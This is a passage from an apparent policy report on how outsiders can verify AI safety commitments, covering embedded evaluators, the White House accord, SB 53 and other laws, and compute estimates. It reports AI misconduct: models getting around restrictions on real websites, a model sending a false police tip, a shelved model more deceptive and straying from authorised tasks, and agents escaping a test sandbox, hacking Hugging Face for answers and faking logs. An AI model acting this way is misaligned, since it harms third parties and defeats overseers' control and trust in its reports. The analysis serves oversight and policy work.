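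METR, an outsider, examined a threshold and the evidence, and published its doubt about whether the company was still below it. This is close to the check that the Seoul text calls for, and nobody could have made it from public documents. But even with high access, METR could only say "plausible", so using an outside judge doesn't solve the problem Anthropic had with its biology thresholds.

### OpenAI's four assessors

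Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge of employee-level access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Between them they will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

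Each assessor works within an agreed scope, in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's protocols also cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and the waiting period before an assessor can work for OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two of the assessors have described their part in more detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's plan to look for attempts by models to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Apollo will investigate whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*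 describes the narrower task of reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), and judging how well those tests capture what the models do.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Attempts by models to subvert alignment or control | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
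| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Training, tests and internal use, under scoped rules | Internal tests of models after their main training |
| Company's control over publication | Redaction in set categories, no veto | Redaction of confidential material, requests for delay | Redaction of confidential material, requests for delay |

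Even if both pilots began the day they were announced, Transluce's would end in late December and Apollo Research's in March 2027. The most valuable term in Apollo's agreement may be the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If the AI company refuses to show Apollo a model's logs, readers should at least be able to learn that the conclusions don't cover that model.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were disappointed with the programme, which they said fell far short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the September pledge. The programme plausibly does meet a weaker commitment, the accord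 that OpenAI had signed at the White House. OpenAI cited that accord, and not Altman's pledge, when it announced the pilots.

Judging by the terms, the criticism is fair, because an employee's access is not limited to six weeks with one set of tests. Outsiders can rarely compare an AI promise with what followed, but they could here because Altman had named a fairly clear standard and the assessors published their conditions.

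### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in Seoul, did not sign this accord.

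Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
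- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the text leaves open turning the steps into law later.

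It also had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if either side publishes it |
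| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors, who would examine whether the company is complying | Very little, and a company that tries and fails has kept its word |

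There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, agree to a schedule of several years and still comply. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board, so a serious finding need not become public. It is also unclear what counts as hiring an auditor. The September text allows an "evaluator", which describes METR well, but METR takes no payment and has never claimed to certify anyone's controls.

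The case for the accord is that it gets several rival companies to accept outside scrutiny at once, while Congress is at an impasse on AI law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. Brundage and colleagues, writing before the accord, argue more generally for private auditors because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all of the checking themselves. The December dates also help, because from January anyone can ask a signatory who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

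### Who chooses the auditor

The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same commitment with assessments that differ vastly in rigour. An assessment firm might evaluate controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the worst risks. Customers might then read the favourable result as an endorsement of the whole system.

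Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit if the government or the market required accreditation. But the gap she describes is real. Brundage and colleagues proposed rules on each of these points eight months before the companies signed.

Chiodo told Krywko that embedded evaluators who get a badge and a desk, and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University who also runs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the company's right to redact. Amodei has ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects commercial and political interests to decide what is redacted. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting parts of the November assessment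 is plausible, so the redactions don't prove her right, though they show how much a company can remove on such grounds.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, it has only the authority over Anthropic that Anthropic chooses to grant, and its people are too close to the company to pass the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

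METR's review in November counts against the strongest version of this argument, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. But the disagreement was mild, and both sides thought the risk was low. How METR would handle a finding that threatened a major release remains untested.

METR's refusal of payment removes one source of pressure. But in the Gujarat experiment, the factories also lost the power to choose their auditors, whereas Anthropic still chooses METR. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, and even an unpaid evaluator can lose the access its work depends on. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings.

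Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Rubio-Licht (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026) that outside testers can find flaws before release but can't by themselves change what companies do. In her view, that also requires standards of measurement, channels for reporting a failed check to the people it affects, and a duty to fix what the testers find. In terms of the deterrence inequality, an embedded evaluator can greatly raise the chance of detecting a breach, but the penalty still depends on whoever reads the report.

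### Incidents that companies disclosed

Two events in autumn 2026 show how much outsiders still depend on what a company chooses to tell them when no law requires it to report.

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had acted on real websites in unintended ways during tests and staff use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal, but it cut off all its internal evaluations from the live internet.

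Fortune and The Business Times reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip went to a spam folder. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

The police had the false tip in their files but couldn't have traced it to a model, because a false tip from a model looks much like one from a person. Only Anthropic's logs linked the tip to the model. An embedded evaluator could in principle have found the log entry, and METR's terms now cover incidents. But Anthropic's own staff had the logs all summer, so access would have shortened the delay only if somebody had been searching them for this kind of behaviour.

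Disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. A developer that has reported nothing may have safer models or may not have looked for incidents. If outsiders lowered a company's rating for each incident it disclosed, they would favour the companies that search least, much as investors may have punished the companies that openly admitted missing an emissions target.

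The other event concerns GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that outsiders never saw. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

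OpenAI tested a model, disliked the result and held the model back, which appears to be what the Seoul signatories promised to do. The decision probably cost the company money, so it is better evidence of care than an announcement that a model has passed. But outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed, and the doubts about Anthropic's pause in releases apply here too.

In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model may have passed tests that the old one failed, or OpenAI may have judged it by a different standard. To find out which, an independent evaluator would have to run the same tests on both models, but only OpenAI has GPT-6.1 Astra.

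## Laws that require AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks

An embedded evaluator sees only what the company has agreed to show, but a state can demand records the company would rather keep private. The state can also fine the company for what the records contain without publishing them. Similarly, your neighbours can't read your tax return, but lying on it is still risky because the tax office can ask for receipts.

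A law can require an AI company to publish its safety commitments, make it an offence to break them or lie about them, and protect employees who report breaches to officials with the power to demand evidence. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, works roughly this way. The public sees only the commitments and any lawsuit that follows, perhaps much later.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the law sets civil penalties only for large ones.

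SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests to run.

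| Duty of a large developer | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework, and any material change with the reasons for it | Changes within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Publish a report on each new model that summarises risk assessments and their results | By the day of release | The public, with redactions |
| Summarise assessments of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
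| Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same office, or an appropriate authority such as the police in urgent cases |

Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later. The confidential reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish annual summaries of the incident reports that do not name companies.

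SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If a covered employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed the group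 of covered employees. Other employees still have the state's general whistleblower protections.

The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, so an employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a breach may have less protection than one who tells the state. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

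### A skipped test

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help make biological weapons. A release is running late, so a manager cancels the two-week test. The public report on the new model then presents the previous model's reassuring result as the new model's.

If a company skipped a test, perhaps a dozen people would know, mainly the testers and whoever approved the release. Customers wouldn't notice. The company wouldn't have to file an incident report, because a skipped test has not hurt anyone. The state would probably find out only if an employee told it. A tester is a covered employee, but an engineer who only noticed that nobody had booked computing time for the test might not be.

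SB 53 doesn't give officials a right to inspect a developer or test its models. However, the attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena for the test logs, the manager's messages and the unredacted report. If the company has complete logs for earlier models but none for this one, it will find it hard to explain where the result came from.

A company whose framework said it "will generally" run the test would also have a better defence than one whose framework said it "will". The company could also have changed its framework. Because the law allows 30 days to publish a change, it could apparently have deleted the test on 1 March, released the model on 2 March and told the public on 31 March, although the copied result would still be a false statement.

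The attorney general might count three violations: breaking the framework, making a false statement and publishing a defective report. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them, but three would bring the maximum fine to $3 million. Suppose the company has annual revenue of $20 billion and gains $20 million by releasing two weeks early. If an employee reports 30% of such breaches, the state investigates half of the reported ones and wins two-thirds of those cases, the probability of a penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × ⅔, or 0.1. With no false positives, the deterrence inequality gives

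(*p* − *q*)*F* = 0.1 × $3 million = $300,000

This is far below the gain of $20 million. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough, because a company that was certain to pay the full $3 million would still gain $17 million. If the probability of paying were 0.1, the total penalty would have to reach $200 million to offset the gain. Legal costs might make up part of the difference, as might the loss of customers and employees once a lawsuit made the conduct public, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee any of these losses.

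### The first year of enforcement

California had announced no lawsuit or fine under SB 53 by early December 2026. The earliest prominent allegation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that at this risk level the framework required special safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, and that the Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

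OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model couldn't. It called its wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for whether a model could work this way. Some safety researchers thought the wording was clear. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

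The group could make this allegation without a leak because the framework and the report on the model were both public. Requiring companies to publish these documents can therefore expose some breaches without a whistleblower. It would not expose the breach in the invented case, because the public documents there are consistent with each other and the lie is in the result they report.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher that draws on the Midas Project's tracking, makes a similar complaint about Google. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test after the update, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material improvement. The company first pointed to its evaluation of the older model, then said it had done additional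 evaluations. Outsiders couldn't check the second claim from the published documents.

SB 53's incident rules did not require a report on the summer's most serious known incident. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents took part in the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

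KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that companies must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes only tests designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, so there was at least an argument that the law required a report.

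In response, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a joint letter from several states on 4 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had already investigated the hack with OpenAI's permission, but they agreed to look at only 18 days and not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Bonta is not bound by those terms. His office hasn't said that OpenAI violated SB 53, and the investigation may lead to a case under a different law.

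OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies are still training and testing models. This rule would address the gap that the hack exposed, but it would also cost smaller competitors relatively more, as the head of one AI control company pointed out.

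In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. He also signed two laws on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from 2029 only registered auditors may audit for compliance with state law. SB 53 still doesn't require an audit, so outside checks remain largely voluntary.

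### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

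New York's act, however, creates a specialist office in the Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the department has broad enforcement authority. Specialists are more likely than a general prosecutor to notice that a report omits a test. In the invented case, though, the penalty for a first violation would be no higher than under SB 53.

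The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with it. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to write a framework, follow it and send it to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model. The public may get only a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

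The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026 under the act's timetable. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force, with enforcement powers since August |
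| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Maximum for a first violation by a company with $20 billion in revenue | $1 million | $1 million | $600 million |

If the chance of a penalty for the skipped test were again 0.1, the maximum EU fine would have an expected value of $60 million, three times the company's gain. A fine of one-third the maximum would be just enough to deter the company. This comparison favors the EU, because regulators rarely impose the maximum and an American employee may be less likely to contact EU regulators. However, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, which could expose a false test result without a whistleblower.

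Like the EU deforestation regulation, these rules depend on companies wanting access to the European market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026), from GovAI, notes that developers have sometimes released models there late or not at all.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any unfair or deceptive business practice. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation begun that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people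 at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

This power can cover voluntary pledges, since a company may deceive its customers by advertising a safety practice that it doesn't follow. In the invented case, the FTC could investigate the copied test result even if SB 53 didn't exist. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, which is harder for a technical report than for an advertisement. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek an order that governs the company's conduct for years and fine later breaches. The FTC hasn't announced a finding against either company.

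### The models withdrawn in June 2026

The US government has already used a much stronger sanction than a $1 million fine. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

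If the two models had together earned a hypothetical $10 million a day, the 19 days would have cost Anthropic $190 million, close to the $200 million needed to deter the skipped test. But no official publicly found that Anthropic had broken its framework or any other pledge.

The deterrence inequality implies that even a penalty this heavy gives a developer no reason to run the test if careful and careless companies are equally likely to lose their models. The government may have had good security reasons that it couldn't publish. But The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what conduct would keep a model on the market, and developers may learn mainly to stay on good terms with officials.

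### Trusting companies before verifying

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may entrench the wrong practices, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the report says the state should let them choose their methods, make them disclose the evidence and give public bodies the means to check it. Governments can then use what they learn to write better rules.

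They call SB 53 a first step and say that California needs stronger independent evaluation and enough information on serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports the call for incident information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. It notes that Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, as the report discloses.

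The main objection is that verification achieves little if a company can set itself an easy standard. Gallagher's best example is Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. She says it is much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Complying with it is easy, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic does. SB 53 still gives the voluntary policy some legal weight, because it prohibits false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk in any document. But Anthropic can openly weaken that policy, as it did in February 2026, without making a false statement.

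Gallagher argues that companies shouldn't write the standards they have to meet. In American accounting, for example, a specialist non-profit supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules that auditors apply to companies. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report who now works at OpenAI, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, which is why she favours an expert body. The EU has gone partway. Independent experts drafted its code after consulting companies and others, but each developer still proposes its own thresholds for unacceptable risk, which the Commission can challenge.

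## What can be measured of AI development from outside

A regulator with the right powers can demand a company's test records, but most outsiders must rely on what they can observe. The most visible part of AI development is the data centre, where thousands of specialised chips train and run models. Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to a hectare of cleared forest, because the data centres that supply it use land and electricity, and satellites can find them. AI has no agreed equivalent of the tonne of carbon dioxide, although OpenAI and Anthropic argued over a candidate in November and December 2026.

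### Counting fans from space

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how it estimates their size. Researchers start from news reports, company announcements and permits. They search satellite images for cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Free images from Sentinel-2, which INPE also uses to map clearing in the Amazon, show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the cooling fans, the researchers need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

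The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

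Backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which gives their number and power. These figures can help estimate how much power the whole site can draw, because companies often install enough backup for all of it, though the largest sites increasingly have less.

Epoch AI's cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison. The model is probably less accurate than that range suggests, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same figures. They estimate that 80% of their power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated its power at 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

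Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It misses many sites below 100 MW, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its work harder to repeat.

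Attribution is a problem here too, because contracts to rent computing power are often secret. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a site in Memphis, Tennessee, whose chips belong to SpaceXAI but also serve Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. An image of the roof doesn't show how the three companies divide the chips.

### From megawatts to a month of computation

Colossus 2 had about 946 MW of IT power in November 2026, second to the 1,037 MW of a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Converting 946 MW into a month of training takes several assumptions:

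- the site runs at its full 946 MW;
- all its chips are Nvidia B200s, which draw up to 1,200 watts each;
- other computing equipment multiplies the power needed per chip by 1.74, a factor that Epoch AI uses;
- each chip can perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 8-bit precision common in large training runs;
- training achieves 40% of that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other;
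- the whole site does nothing but train for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds.

The number of chips is then

946,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 453,000

and the month's computation is

453,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations

The chips would match the peak performance of about 1.14 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Epoch AI estimates 1.112 million and believes the site also has B300 chips.

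If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the computation could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.3 × 10²⁷. The total would halve if training achieved only 20% of peak performance, and satellites cannot measure that percentage. The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Chinese data centre at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2.

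Even the low estimate is 17 times the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. On the central estimate, Colossus 2 could reach that threshold in about 31 hours. But these figures estimate only how much training a company could do there. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, some considerably less, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

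The disclosure is a problem for monitoring AI from space. At 40% of peak performance, about 16,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, they would need roughly 14 MW, far below the size at which Epoch AI starts to miss sites. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power, since smaller, unmonitored sites could become dangerous sooner. A reader replied that McCandlish had referred only to "most" models, so the most capable ones may have used more computing power.

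None of these numbers shows whether a company ran a safety test. A test for biological weapons abilities that occupied 1,000 chips for two weeks would use 0.2% of the chips at Colossus 2, far less than the error in the estimate. Even a perfect electricity meter wouldn't help much, because a chip testing a model can draw the same power as one answering customers.

### Checking what the chips did

Researchers have proposed ways to verify an agreement that limits how large a model anyone may train. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) combines several of them in one scheme.

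Measuring AI development from outside starts with counting chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a registry could track each chip by serial number from the factory to a data centre. Manufacturers and cloud companies already have many of the necessary records, but nobody has a complete registry. With one, inspectors could visit data centres and check the chips there against it. Arms-control inspectors do similar work with missiles, but no international AI agreement yet provides for such visits. The auditors now working inside AI companies are there by invitation.

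A chip count puts an upper limit on how much a signatory could have computed, but doesn't show what it computed. To allow a verifier to check that, a developer could save copies of a model at regular intervals during training, along with the data used between them. The verifier would load one copy, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result matched the next copy. If a developer had falsified 50 of 1,000 stretches, a verifier who repeated 60 at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), using 6% of the original computation.

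Researchers have tried this on small models. It still needs work at the scale of the largest models, partly because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small mismatches, which a developer could exploit to cheat. A developer could also leave an entire training run out of the records, so the verifier still needs the chip count.

Secure hardware could produce the record itself. A chip with a built-in secret key can sign a statement that it ran a particular program, a process known as attestation. Nvidia's recent chips can already attest that they are genuine and running approved low-level software, which lets a customer trust a rented machine. Under an international agreement, verifiers would have to trust hardware held by the party under suspicion, which is much harder. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing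 keys from Intel processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

| Method | State in December 2026 | Evidence about a limit on scale | Evidence about a safety pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite estimates | In use | Roughly how much computing power a site has | None |
| Chip registry | Possible with existing technology, but incomplete | How much computing power a signatory has | None directly |
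| Inspections | Established in arms control, with no AI agreement yet | Whether the chips match the registry | Some, if inspectors may also read test records |
| Re-running part of the training | Needs research for the largest models | Whether a declared training run is genuine | Whether a recorded test gives the recorded result |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Basic form on sale, tamper resistance needs research | Which programs ran, and for how long | Whether a particular test ran on a particular model |

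The last two methods could verify some safety promises directly. For example, they could expose the invented company that skipped a test and published its previous model's result as the new one's. If the law required a signed record containing a digital fingerprint of the tested model, anyone with access could compare that fingerprint with the released model's and see that they differed. The record still wouldn't show whether the test was good or how hard the testers had tried. A limit on scale avoids this problem because it only specifies a number of operations.

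### OpenAI's proposal for a common yardstick

Computing power becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as algorithms improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity instead.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge quantity of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) defines the surprisal of each token in a text as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The average surprisal over the text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and 2 raised to that power is the perplexity.

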